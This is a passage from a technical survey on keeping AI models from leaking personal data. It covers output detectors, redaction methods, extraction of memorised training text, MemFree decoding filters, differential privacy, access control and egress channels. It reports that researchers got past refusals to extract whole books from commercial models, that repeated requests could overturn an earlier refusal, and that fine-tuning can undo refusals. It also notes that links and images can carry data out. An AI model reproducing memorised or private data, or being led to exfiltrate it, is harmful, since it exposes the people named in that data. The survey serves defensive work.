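Besides reasoning, the second request asked the model to recall the earlier conversation and fill in a structured reply, so the 34-point increase may not be due to reasoning alone. A separate experiment that varied the number of reasoning tokens gives some further evidence that reasoning increases leakage. Most models leaked more as soon as they had any reasoning budget, but larger budgets made little further difference. For o3, leakage rose gradually from almost nothing at 138 tokens to 53% at 1,035, partly because the smaller budgets cut its replies short.

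They then tested four types of gatekeeper, a check that decides whether output contains a leak. The first used patterns, and the second was a simple classifier based on which words appear. The third was GLiNER2, an NER model that takes the names of the categories to look for as part of its input. The fourth was a language-model judge, which they tried with two models.

Their main score starts from F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

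$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The risk-weighted version averages F1 over the types of data, with heavier weights for more dangerous ones:

$$F1_{risk} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,F1_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Names, sex, job titles and company names each have a weight of 1. Dates of birth, phone numbers, email addresses and two kinds of network address each have a weight of 3, and card and social security numbers each have a weight of 9. The weights add up to 37, so card and social security numbers determine nearly half of the score (18/37), and a gatekeeper that missed every name would lose less than 3% of it.

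| Gatekeeper | Recall | Risk-weighted F1 | Share of output tokens that are unmasked sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 41.4% | 0.632 | 2.48% |
| Word-based classifier | 32.1% | 0.310 | 1.17% |
| GLiNER2 | 56.0% | 0.841 | 0.10% |
| Judge (o4-mini) | 49.2% | 0.682 | 2.01% |
| Judge (Claude Opus) | 84.8% | 0.741 | 0.23% |

The Opus judge found far more items overall, while GLiNER2 did better on the dangerous ones. The confidence intervals for their risk-weighted scores overlap widely, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The patterns were crude and covered only seven of the 11 types, so a carefully maintained set would probably do better.

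Performance also depended on which model's output the gatekeeper checked. The Opus judge scored above 0.99 on text from Llama and Mixtral but only 0.256 on text from DeepSeek-R1, where the patterns scored highest, at 0.637. Ahrend and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning restates the data in altered forms, but they did not test this. An operator who changes the main model should therefore retest the gatekeeper. If the application can do without the reasoning, not showing or storing it is simpler still.

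### What to do with a detected item

If a pipeline has found all five items in the example, it can handle them in several ways.

| Method | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Blocking | A notice that the answer contains restricted information |
| Masking | [REDACTED] ([REDACTED]) approved the [REDACTED] refund to card [REDACTED]. The billing script logs in with the access key [REDACTED]. |
| Consistent placeholders | [PERSON_1] ([EMAIL_1]) approved the [PROJECT_1] refund to card [CARD_1]. The billing script logs in with the access key [KEY_1]. |
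| Rewriting | A manager approved the refund to the customer's card. The billing script logs in with a stored key. |

Blocking the whole answer is the safest way to handle a correct detection, since it also withholds any sensitive items the detector missed. But it is the most disruptive option when the detection is a false positive. It suits access keys because hardly any answer needs to contain one.

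Masking keeps the rest of the answer, but every removed item looks the same. If one person approved the refund and another rejected it, the reader could not tell that they were different people. Consistent placeholders solve this by giving each value its own label. They are particularly useful when a company redacts a prompt before sending it to an outside model, because the company can put the real values back into the model's reply. However, the table that links labels to values is then sensitive too.

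Rewriting produces natural text and hides that anything was removed. Placeholders show what kind of item was removed and where, which can help someone guess it. But the rewritten example describes Keller as a manager and the card as a customer's, and neither detail is in the original. Such errors are harder to notice than placeholders because the text reads naturally.

### Four redaction designs compared

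*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time consistent placeholders add and how much content they lose. It compared regex alone, Presidio, a hybrid that used Presidio only for names and relied on patterns for the rest, and a fast hybrid that ran only spaCy's NER component alongside the patterns. All four redacted text being sent to an outside model, so the results do not directly measure redaction of the model's answers.

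The text consisted of 100 synthetic CVs averaging 523 characters. Each contained nine pieces of personal data to remove and six business terms to keep, such as skills and employers. All the designs also had a known-entity rule, a small form of record matching. The application already had the name of each CV's subject, so the software searched for that name directly.

| Design | Personal data caught | Business terms kept | Median delay (ms) | Slowest 5% took at least (ms) |
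|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex only | 88.9% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Presidio | 100% | 100% | 37.59 | 49.96 |
| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 30.23 | 43.42 |
| Fast hybrid | 100% | 100% | 13.48 | 17.10 |

Regex missed 100 of the 900 items, which were the names of the referees listed at the end of each CV. Every CV therefore leaked one name. Recall was 88.9% by item, but zero by document if success means removing every item in the document.

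The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The 100 referees shared only five names, so the NER model had to recognise just those five. It also tagged "jack" in "pallet jack", a warehouse tool, as a person, and the researchers added a list of such words to ignore, so the 100% retention partly reflects fitting to these CVs. Yashwant and colleagues say they expect misses on real text.

The timing results should carry over better. The median call to the language model took 9,120 milliseconds, so even Presidio added only 0.41%. For documents ten times as long, they estimate that the fast hybrid would take about 135 milliseconds. Presidio also needed five seconds to start, which matters for services that often launch new processes. (Where to run a check in the request's path is a separate question, taken up later with the cost of filtering.)

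The software gave each distinct string its own placeholder, so "Andre Kowalczyk" became [PERSON_1] and "Andre", later in the same CV, became [PERSON_2]. A model processing the redacted CV could therefore treat them as two people. Linking a first name to the full name would fix this in most cases, but would wrongly merge two people called Andre.

### Redaction by a language model

A language model can use context to find sensitive items and remove them smoothly. In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) built such a redactor for models trained on cyber threat reports, which contain network addresses, email addresses, domain names, port numbers and software versions that can reveal a victim's weaknesses. When the models had no defence, the researchers recovered between 12% and 22% of the items in each category from memorised training text. The next section covers this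 kind of leakage.

CTIGuardian uses one additional language model for two steps. A classifier first refuses prompts that seek sensitive data, including indirect or disguised requests. A redactor then rewrites the answers to the remaining prompts. The model learns both tasks from a few examples in its instructions, so nobody has to write a pattern for each format.

With GPT-4o mini in this role, no network or email addresses leaked on either of two datasets. Leakage of software versions fell from about 20% to 6.7% on one dataset and 5.4% on the other. With Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, about 10% of versions still leaked on each dataset. Presidio leaked more than CTIGuardian in every category, even with extra patterns for ports, versions and disguised addresses. It missed unusual spellings of email and network addresses that the language model detected.

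This comparison favours CTIGuardian because Presidio had no classifier in front of it to refuse prompts, so some of the difference may come from refusals rather than better redaction. The classifier with GPT-4o mini also wrongly refused 1.6% of harmless prompts in one dataset and 10.0% in the other. Only exact matches counted as leaks, so a rewritten sentence that still conveyed the secret would have counted as safe.

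Presidio's output stayed closer in meaning to the original text, with a similarity of at least 99.6%, compared with 96–98% for CTIGuardian with GPT-4o mini. But a redactor can also score higher on this measure by leaving secrets in place. CTIGuardian's two steps together took 2.28 seconds on average, a noticeable delay in a conversation. The test data came from public threat reports, though GPT-4 restructured one of the two datasets and the researchers then enlarged it artificially.

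Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *PRvL*, trained several language models to copy a text while replacing personal data with placeholders. They compared them with a conventional named-entity recognition (NER) model based on BERT, an older and smaller language model that labels words without generating text. The scores below are for BERT and a fine-tuned DeepSeek model, both trained on English.

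| Test text | BERT recall | BERT precision | DeepSeek recall | DeepSeek precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, same dataset as training | 98.2% | 90.7% | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| Spanish | 88.5% | 40.8% | 94.2% | 92.7% |
| Italian | 91.5% | 30.1% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| English, different dataset | 73.7% | 66.3% | 68.7% | 86.6% |

BERT and DeepSeek both found nearly all the personal data in familiar English text. In Spanish and Italian, BERT kept its recall fairly high only by masking a lot of harmless text, while DeepSeek remained accurate. But on an unfamiliar English dataset, DeepSeek missed almost a third of the personal data. The best model on that dataset, GPT-4 with retrieved examples of correct redaction, had a recall of 77.6%. Garza and colleagues conclude that language models generalise well, but the last row supports this only for precision. The Spanish and Italian texts were translations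 or used English templates, so they probably resembled the training data more than the unfamiliar English texts did.

A redactor that generates a new copy of the text also takes longer on longer text. For 150 tokens, the DeepSeek model took 1.5 seconds and GPT-4 took 7.9 seconds. An NER model avoids this delay because it labels all the words of a short text in one pass.

### How far these scores apply to real text

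*PRvL*, *SafeGPT*, *Mind the Gap*, *Safer Reasoning Traces* and the comparison of four redaction designs all use synthetic personal data. This protects real people and gives researchers exact answers to score against. But generated text tends to repeat the same layouts and label each item clearly, so recall is probably lower on real conversations.

*GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that a detector trained entirely on synthetic text achieved the highest F1 of the detectors tested on naturally occurring legal and medical documents. Synthetic training data can therefore work. But the comparison only ranks detectors against one another, so it doesn't show that a high score on a synthetic test is reliable.

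Scores also depend on how the labels define sensitive data. Hsu and Berlin of Cisco, testing their own detector, scored the same outputs against two sets of labels for the same public dataset. For social security numbers, recall was 92.3% with labels based on their own definitions and 23.7% with the original labels. The original labels often marked a string as a passport or social security number when nothing in the sentence indicated one. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disagreements over these numbers and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time, so the new labels are probably better but far from certain.

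Hsu and Berlin's method of setting the threshold is worth copying, though. They ran each detector on 100,000 real chat conversations and chose the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged a category in no more than 0.1% of them before comparing recall. This prevents a detector from looking good because it flags everything, and an operator can do the same with its own traffic. Their detector took a median of 20 milliseconds per text on a GPU, compared with 174 for OpenAI's Privacy Filter.

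OpenAI released Privacy Filter on April 22, 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). OpenAI says the model has frontier ability to detect personal data. It covers eight categories, including names, addresses and passwords. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text* reports that it has trouble with non-English text and that OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses. Hsu and Berlin measured recall of about 99% for email addresses, but *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports overall recall of 62.7% on the 100 synthetic examples supplied with the model. Non-English addresses accounted for the largest share of the misses. An operator therefore needs recall figures for each type of data it handles.

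### Why the recipient matters

Even perfect detection of names and numbers would not determine whether to remove them, because that depends on who would receive them. Keller's colleague in accounts may need her name and email address to process the refund, but a supplier who asks about the same payment should probably receive neither. A personnel officer may have a legitimate reason to read why an employee is on medical leave, while the employee's team may need only the return date.

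Garza and colleagues cite contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is proper to pass on information depends on the kind of information, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it and under what conditions. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness has not agreed to let the doctor tell an employer.

A detector that sees only the text cannot make this decision. Let $D(x)$ be its decision about text $x$, and suppose the right decision is to release $x$ to one person and withhold it from another. $D(x)$ is the same in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. If a share $p$ of the people who would receive $x$ are entitled to it, the lowest possible error rate is

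$$\min(p,\;1-p)$$

For example, if 70% of requests for a customer's phone number come from staff who need it, always releasing the number is wrong 30% of the time and always withholding it is wrong 70% of the time. More training data cannot reduce the error below 30%, because the text does not show whether the person asking needs the number.

The remedy is to separate detecting identifiers from deciding which ones to redact. Hsu and Berlin designed their detector to report every identifier that the context makes clear, including business phone numbers, and to let each application decide which ones matter. The application can then check them against the recipient's permissions (covered in a later section). It should take the recipient's identity from the login system, because anyone can claim in a chat to be a personnel officer.

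Whether to redact a detail sometimes depends on the surrounding text, since a name may belong to a private customer or to a public official. *ReCoPII* (2026) tests this using text in which some personal details should be masked and others kept. The best of three prompted language models, GPT-4o mini, reached an F1 of only 60.7%.

### Paraphrase, translation and disclosure in pieces

All these detectors work best when a sensitive item appears whole and in its usual form. Patterns depend on particular characters, record matching on particular strings, and NER models on name-like words in familiar contexts. They may therefore miss an answer that conveys the same fact in a different form.

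An answer that refers to "the person who runs billing in the Leeds office" identifies Keller to anyone who knows the company, even though it contains no name. A language-model judge might detect this, but only if it has information showing that a single person fits the description. Translation can change the alphabet, the word order and the format of numbers and dates. Hsu and Berlin's detector found at least 96.9% of card, social security and tax numbers in six European languages but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu, even though the texts were not written to evade detection.

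*REDACT* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of how well tools detect partial and obfuscated mentions of sensitive data. Presidio's recall was 2% for partial mentions and 7% for obfuscated ones. For the most sensitive category of data, its recall was also 7%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so even the language models missed about a quarter of these items.

Disclosure over several answers is harder to detect because no single answer need contain anything sensitive. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, and four answers reveal someone's department, office, starting year and pay grade. If these facts are independent and are shared by one employee in 20, 10, 10 and 5 respectively, the expected number of employees who match all four is

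$$\frac{10{,}000}{20 \times 10 \times 10 \times 5} = 1$$

Each answer alone leaves at least 500 candidates. A detector that checks answers separately would have no basis for blocking any of them, but one that checks the whole conversation might. The operator would then have to store what each user has learned, which creates another sensitive record. Even that record would not help if the user asked the questions from several accounts or already knew some of the facts.

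## Preventing the release of memorised training data

The detectors described so far look for types of sensitive item, such as card numbers. They will miss a confidential report or a chapter of a novel that a model reproduces from its training data, unless the passage contains such an item. An operator who has the training text can instead compare the model's output with that text.

### How researchers measure memorisation

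A model has memorised a text if its weights hold enough information to reproduce it. The standard test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data. The test succeeds if the model outputs the other 50 tokens exactly. An exact match of 50 tokens, or about 38 words, is very unlikely to happen by chance.

This test misses some memorised text because a single changed comma counts as a failure. Researchers also often run it by having the model always choose its most probable token, which gives only a yes or no for each passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) instead calculates a minimum probability that the model will produce the passage with at most a few changes. For the open model OLMo 2 32B, 2.57% of the Wikipedia sequences tested were extractable when near-exact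 copies counted, compared with 1.42% when only exact copies did. Some passages with no measurable risk of exact copying had a more than 85% chance of being reproduced almost word for word.

In the first well-known extraction study, Carlini and colleagues (2021) showed that GPT-2 could output personal information about people in its training data. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) cite the study as an example of the privacy risk in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted gigabytes of training data from open models. They also made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its normal rate, so its chat assistant training had made memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it.

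### Whole books from production models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book in order and almost exactly. Their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* follow.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of main stage |
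|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, while the researchers had to get around refusals in the other two. Each row is a single run with its own settings, so the table does not rank the models. Newer models have since replaced all four. Most of the other books yielded 10% or less. A novel published after the models' training data ended yielded nothing, which supports the idea that the models had memorised the text they reproduced.

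Some of these services had runtime checks against copying. Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to documentation about copyrighted text. Whether a check intervened depended partly on reply length, which suggests that the checks were applied to each reply separately. An operator could instead add up the matching text over a whole conversation. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it sometimes accepted a request that it had refused earlier, so a refusal does not show that the model has not memorised the text.

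Models are most likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data, and a famous novel appears in many copies across the internet. The book results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model would reproduce one customer's record. Additional training on a small private collection can still create a serious risk, as the leaks from the models trained on threat reports showed.

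Additional training can also make a model reproduce text it memorised earlier. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) trained models on some of an author's books and found that they could then reproduce as much as 60% of other books by the same author. Retraining by customers may undo a model's learned refusals, so providers that allow it need an output check outside the model.

### Blocking copied sequences during decoding

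The simplest check compares a finished answer with the protected text and generates a new answer if it finds a match. This can fail repeatedly when the model is very confident in the memorised passage. Ippolito and colleagues developed MemFree, which checks each token before the model commits to it:

1. Before deployment, the operator splits the protected text into every overlapping sequence of 10 tokens and adds each one to an index.
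2. During decoding, the model proposes its next token.
3. The software joins that token to the nine before it and looks up the resulting sequence.
4. If the sequence is in the index, the software sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. Otherwise the token goes into the answer.

Suppose a hospital has trained a model on notes that include the sentence "The patient in bed four was admitted on Tuesday with pneumonia", and each word is one token. The model has written the first nine words, and its next word would be "with". That would complete a sequence in the index, so the filter blocks it. The model then writes "for pneumonia" instead. The filter has prevented an exact copy, but the reader still learns the diagnosis.

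Training sets are too large to search in full at every step, so MemFree records the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact index that can be checked for an item without storing the item itself. The filter is a row of $m$ bits, all initially 0. To add a sequence, the software applies $k$ hash functions, each of which maps it to a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it checks the same positions. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence was never added. If all are 1, it probably was, but other sequences may have set those bits.

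With $N$ sequences in the index, the probability of such a false positive is about

$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kN/m}\right)^k$$

For a target false-positive rate $p$, the required size is

$$m = \frac{-N\ln p}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

and the best number of hash functions is about $(m/N)\ln 2$. With a billion sequences and a target of 1%, the filter needs 9.6 billion bits, or 1.2 gigabytes, and seven hash functions. Putting these values into the first formula gives $(1 - e^{-7/9.6})^7$, or about 1%.

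At that rate, a 500-token answer that copies nothing would have about five tokens blocked by accident. The model can usually choose another suitable word, but a forced change could corrupt a product code. Lowering the rate to 0.1% takes 1.5 times as much memory and reduces accidental blocks to about one in every two answers.

Ippolito and colleagues applied MemFree to GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. They indexed only sequences that occurred at least ten times, and the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes. They gave the largest model, which has 6 billion parameters, the openings of 30,000 passages from its training data. It completed more than 12,000 of them exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so they were not in the index.

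A private record may also occur only once. Indexing every sequence in the Pile would increase the filter's size to 40.5 gigabytes, which is still practical on a large server. An organisation that has trained a model on its own documents would usually need a much smaller filter. But an operator that rents a model normally has neither its training data nor control over each decoding step, so it can only check finished text against documents it holds.

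Blocking every repeated sequence also blocks legitimate quotations. The paper reports no observable loss of usefulness, but in one test task, summarising US bills, 88.6% of the reference summaries contained at least one blocked sequence, often the name of a law. This figure is a worst case, since a model can write a good summary without matching the reference. The researchers suggest leaving text that is safe to repeat, such as legal documents, out of the index.

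### Why preventing exact copies does not prevent disclosure

When the filter blocks a token, the model outputs the next most probable one, which often has nearly the same meaning. It can then continue the memorised passage until it completes another ten-token match. Most of the 50-token answers in the GPT-Neo tests needed fewer than five changes to pass the filter. Some remained close copies, particularly lists of numbers.

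Ippolito and colleagues measured these near-copies using BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for how much two texts overlap in words and short phrases. They counted a score above 0.75 as approximate memorisation. Without any filter, they found up to twice as many memorised passages this way as with exact matching. This definition can both miss memorised passages and wrongly count others as memorised, because an overlap score does not measure whether a reader would recognise the passage or learn anything private from it.

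The same failure occurred in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with an optional filter to block suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code. Suggestions sometimes passed the filter because they contained a small error or different capitalisation, even though nobody had tried to evade it. Users could also obtain altered versions of memorised code by asking for a different style. An operator could add more variations to the filter's index, but a capable model can produce more than anyone can list. The researchers conclude that preventing exact copies is necessary but not sufficient.

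Later work supports that conclusion. The OLMo results show how much near-copying an exact test can miss, and *SCOPE* (2025) warns that small edits or paraphrases can get past MemFree. An alternative, reversed context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without a protected passage in its input and lowers the probability of the tokens that the passage makes more likely. This can discourage both exact copies and near-copies, but repeatedly running the model with the extra passage takes a lot of computation.

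A system can also build the index separately for each request. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) tested MemFree in this form, blocking sequences from the most relevant passage in a library. This saves memory but does not block copying from other passages. *Anchored Decoding* also proposes its own method that provably reduces copying risk, and *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) offers a certified method. These guarantees suit publishers concerned about copied wording, but they are not enough for a hospital, which also has to keep a diagnosis secret however it is worded.

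### Limiting the influence of each record

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a system outputs, whatever words the output uses. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A randomised system $M$ is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

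The privacy loss $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets how far the probabilities may differ, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failures of that limit. If $\delta$ is zero and an attacker starts with even odds about whether a record is in the data, the attacker can guess correctly with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

That is 52.5% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 73.1% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and more than 99.99% for $\varepsilon = 10$.

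A developer can add noise during training, and the model can then answer any number of questions without further loss of privacy. But this reduces the model's quality, and Ippolito and colleagues noted in 2022 that no leading large language model was trained this way. Differentially private prediction leaves training unchanged and adds noise to the answers, which makes it a runtime control. Cynthia Dwork and Vitaly Feldman set out the idea in *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (2018).

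Suppose a bank divides its past loan decisions into 100 separate parts and trains one model on each. For a new application, 80 models vote to approve and 20 to refuse. Removing any one record can change at most one model's vote. The bank adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $2/\varepsilon$ to each vote total and announces the decision with the larger noisy total. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise would reverse this decision about once in a million times, but it would reverse a 52 to 48 vote 28% of the time. When the models largely agree, the bank can hide one record's influence with little loss of accuracy.

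The same method works with one model and many prompts, each containing examples from a different part of the data. *ContextLeak* (2025) describes two ways to combine the answers. For a choice between categories, the system counts the votes and adds noise. For free text, it converts each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, limits the magnitude of each list, then averages the lists and adds noise. *Private PoEtry* (2026) combines the probabilities behind the answers instead of counting votes, which preserves information about how certain each answer is. It reports an average improvement of 30 percentage points in text classification with four examples.

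PMixED, the method in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), combines models trained on private data with a public model that never saw that data. For each token, it moves the predictions of the models trained on private data towards those of the public model, averages them, and draws the next token from the result. The stricter the privacy limit, the closer the output has to stay to the public model's.

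### Why the privacy budget runs out

Noise protects a single answer, but averaging many answers cancels it. If the bank released 10,000 totals for the same application, each with fresh noise, their average would typically be within about 0.06 votes of the true total, close enough to distinguish 80 votes from 79. The bank could store the first answer and repeat it, but an attacker can ask many different questions whose answers all depend on the same record.

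In the simplest accounting, the losses add up:

$$\varepsilon_{total} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_T$$

*ScoreShield* (2026) gives the example of 100 questions at $\varepsilon = 10$ each, for a total of $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, which gives no meaningful protection. Text uses up the budget quickly because each token is a separate release. To keep a 500-token answer within $\varepsilon = 1$, the system could use only $\varepsilon = 0.002$ per token. In the voting example, the noise would then have a scale of 1,000 votes, although only 100 models vote. More careful accounting allows less noise, but the total $\varepsilon$ still grows with use.

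Dwork and Feldman's approach suits services where each user asks few questions and users do not share the answers. The operator of a public service cannot assume this, given the campaigns described earlier that used thousands of coordinated accounts. One budget for all users would solve this problem, but an attacker could then use it up and leave everyone else with the public model.

*ScoreShield* describes an alternative in which the operator uses the privacy budget once, to make an artificial copy of the data, and then answers unlimited questions from the copy. The protection lasts, but the answers can only be as accurate as the copy. According to the survey *From One Query to Many* (2026), researchers have moved from protecting one answer to protecting a running service, but the way they report budgets has not kept up. A buyer should therefore ask whether a stated $\varepsilon$ covers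 a token, an answer or everything the service will ever release.

### A test with epsilon of about 1

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, measured how quickly PMixED loses accuracy as the same budget covers more text. They used GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) and 2,064 records treated as private, nearly all of them Wikipedia articles. The public model correctly predicted the next token in other Wikipedia articles 24.4% of the time. An average of 32 models trained on the private records, with no privacy protection, was correct 27.9% of the time, so private data could add at most 3.5 percentage points.

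The table shows PMixED's accuracy with a total $\varepsilon$ of about 1. The strict and lenient columns use two ways of converting $\varepsilon$ into PMixED's internal budget, and the lenient one allows more privacy loss.

| Tokens covered by the budget | Accuracy, strict | Accuracy, lenient | Answered by public model alone, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.6% | 26.4% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 73% |
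| 10,000 | 24.7% | 25.1% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 24.5% | 24.6% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.4% | 24.5% | 98% |

The strict version lost about two-thirds of the benefit of the private data even for 100 tokens, which is less than one ordinary answer. For a million tokens it lost 99%. PMixED saves budget by querying a random sample of the private models for each token. As the budget per token shrinks, the sample gets smaller until it is usually empty.

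Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani were promoting a rival method and used a small dataset and at most 32 private models. PMixED's original tests used 80 and found a larger benefit from private data, so the exact losses may not apply to other systems. The decline with length would still occur at any scale because it follows from the budget.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's own method had an accuracy of 30.9% at every length, compared with 31.0% without noise. It trains 128 models on overlapping halves of the data and adds noise only where the models choose different tokens. The models all agreed on the most probable token at 83% of positions. The method was five times slower than running one model, and its guarantee is weaker than that of differential privacy. It limits how much an observer learns on average about which of the 128 known halves the operator used, whereas differential privacy's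 guarantee holds for any dataset. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani set both methods so that someone guessing whether a record was in the data could be right at most 73.1% of the time, but that does not make the guarantees equivalent.

### What each guarantee covers

An exact-match filter protects particular strings for as long as it runs, no matter how many questions users ask, but it does not stop the model from revealing the same facts in other words. A visible block can also indicate that a sequence is probably in the protected data. Private prediction limits what an observer can infer about any one training record, however the output is worded, but only until the privacy budget runs out. It also does not guarantee that a particular string will never appear.

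In another experiment, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced every model whose data included a planted string to reproduce it. With enough noise, an observer could no longer tell whether the data behind the answers contained the string. But the system still output the string in about half of the trials, whether or not the data contained it. They conclude that a service that must keep content secret needs a separate control.

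Differential privacy has a similar weakness when several records contain the same secret. If a password appears in 20 emails and each email is a record, a limit of $\varepsilon = 1$ per record allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, when all 20 are removed. An operator can reduce this risk by removing duplicates or treating all of one person's data as a single record. If the operator already knows the password, searching every answer for it is simpler.

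Neither control covers a document that the application places in the prompt. The filter's index contains training text, and the noise hides the influence of training records, so the model can still quote or summarise a salary file it has just received. *DP-Fusion* (2025) applies differential privacy to the model's input, and *Private-RAG* (2025) applies it to collections of retrieved documents across several questions. These methods may suit questions about patterns across many records. But a useful summary of one contract depends heavily on that contract, and differential privacy limits that dependence. When an employee asks for such a summary, the operator has to decide, before the model receives the contract, whether the employee may read it.

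## Controlling which data the model can read and where it can send it

A model cannot disclose data it never received, even if someone tries to trick it. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure*, a guide for app makers, applies this to databases and private files that the model has no access to. The protection does not depend on a detector or on how a user words a question.

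The same guide suggests an instruction in the system prompt never to reveal personal data. This is much weaker than access control, because the instruction is just more text in the model's input, alongside whatever a user or a planted document adds. Access control uses software outside the model to block access to the data. OWASP recommends least privilege, which means giving each user or process access only to the data it needs.

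### Searching only what the user may read

An assistant with permission-aware retrieval searches with the access rights of the person asking. The application takes the user's identity from the login system, looks up the user's groups, and searches only the documents those groups may open. A common shortcut is to give the assistant one account that can read everything and rely on the model to decide what to share, but access control then depends on the model following instructions.

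The permission filter should run before the search ranks its results. Suppose an employee may read 5% of the company's documents, and the search picks the ten best matches from the whole collection, then discards those she may not read. If permissions are unrelated to relevance, about 60% of searches ($0.95^{10}$) return nothing, even when documents she may read are useful and ranked only slightly lower. Filtering first avoids this and keeps forbidden text out of the application's logs and error messages.

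Search indexes often hold a copy of each document's permissions. If the copy updates only overnight, someone who loses access in the morning can still query the document for the rest of the day, so the application should check permissions with the original system before putting a passage in the prompt. Summaries and stored conversation memory need the same restrictions as the documents they draw on. In a group chat, the search should cover only documents that every member may read.

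None of this helps if the permissions are wrong. A salary file mistakenly shared with the whole company may sit unnoticed in a folder for years, until an assistant starts retrieving it for anyone who asks about pay.

### The ChatGPT session-data bug of March 2023

A shared service also has to isolate each user's session and each tenant (a customer organisation that shares the system with others). The basic method is to store the owner's identity with every item and check it against the logged-in user each time the application reads the item.

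OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a fault that such a comparison can catch. ChatGPT kept user information in a cache to avoid querying its database for every request. The server and the cache communicated through reusable connections that each worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for replies. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover data matched the expected type, the server accepted it, even when it belonged to another user.

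At 1 a.m. on 20 March, a server change caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users saw titles from a stranger's chat history. The bug may also have exposed billing details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who used the service during one nine-hour period. These details included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes that other people saw the data of extremely few subscribers.

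A text filter would not have recognised this fault. A subscriber's account page is supposed to show her name, her email address and the last four digits of her card, and the page looked the same when it showed them to somebody else. Nor would a filter on the model's answers have seen the account pages and confirmation emails, which other software produced. OpenAI patched the library that managed the connections, added checks that cached data matches the requesting user, and examined its logs to find who was affected. (The cache that holds a model's intermediate results needs its own isolation, covered in the next section.)

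### Credentials outside the prompt

An assistant's tools often need a password or access key, and a model can repeat any key that appears in its prompt. It is safer for the model to write a tool call that names only the action. Separate software then checks whether the user may perform that action and, if so, attaches the key and makes the call.

The key should grant little access and expire quickly. A key that can read one calendar for five minutes is probably useless by the time someone finds it in a log, while a permanent administrator's key works until somebody revokes it. Limiting what the key can do matters more than keeping it secret, because a misled model can still request actions that use a hidden key.

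*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies a similar restriction to files. The agent cannot open a file by writing its location as text. It needs an unforgeable token for a folder, and it can narrow that token to a subfolder or a single file but cannot widen it. The software also checks where shortcuts inside the folder lead and refuses any that point outside it.

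### Closing the ways out

Many assistants have to read private data to be useful, so the operator also needs egress controls, which restrict where the data can go. These are the main channels through which data can leave.

| Channel | How data leaves | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Link | The address contains the data and the user clicks on it | Remove links to unapproved sites |
| Image | The display software fetches the address automatically | Do not load images from outside sites |
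| Email or chat | The assistant writes to the wrong person | Restrict recipients or ask the user |
| Other tool calls | A web search, upload or program sends the data | Allow each tool to contact only named destinations |

Software outside the model has to enforce limits on which data the model can read and where it can send that data. A list of approved sites can still let data leak if one of the sites forwards requests elsewhere or lets anyone publish pages and read the visitor logs.

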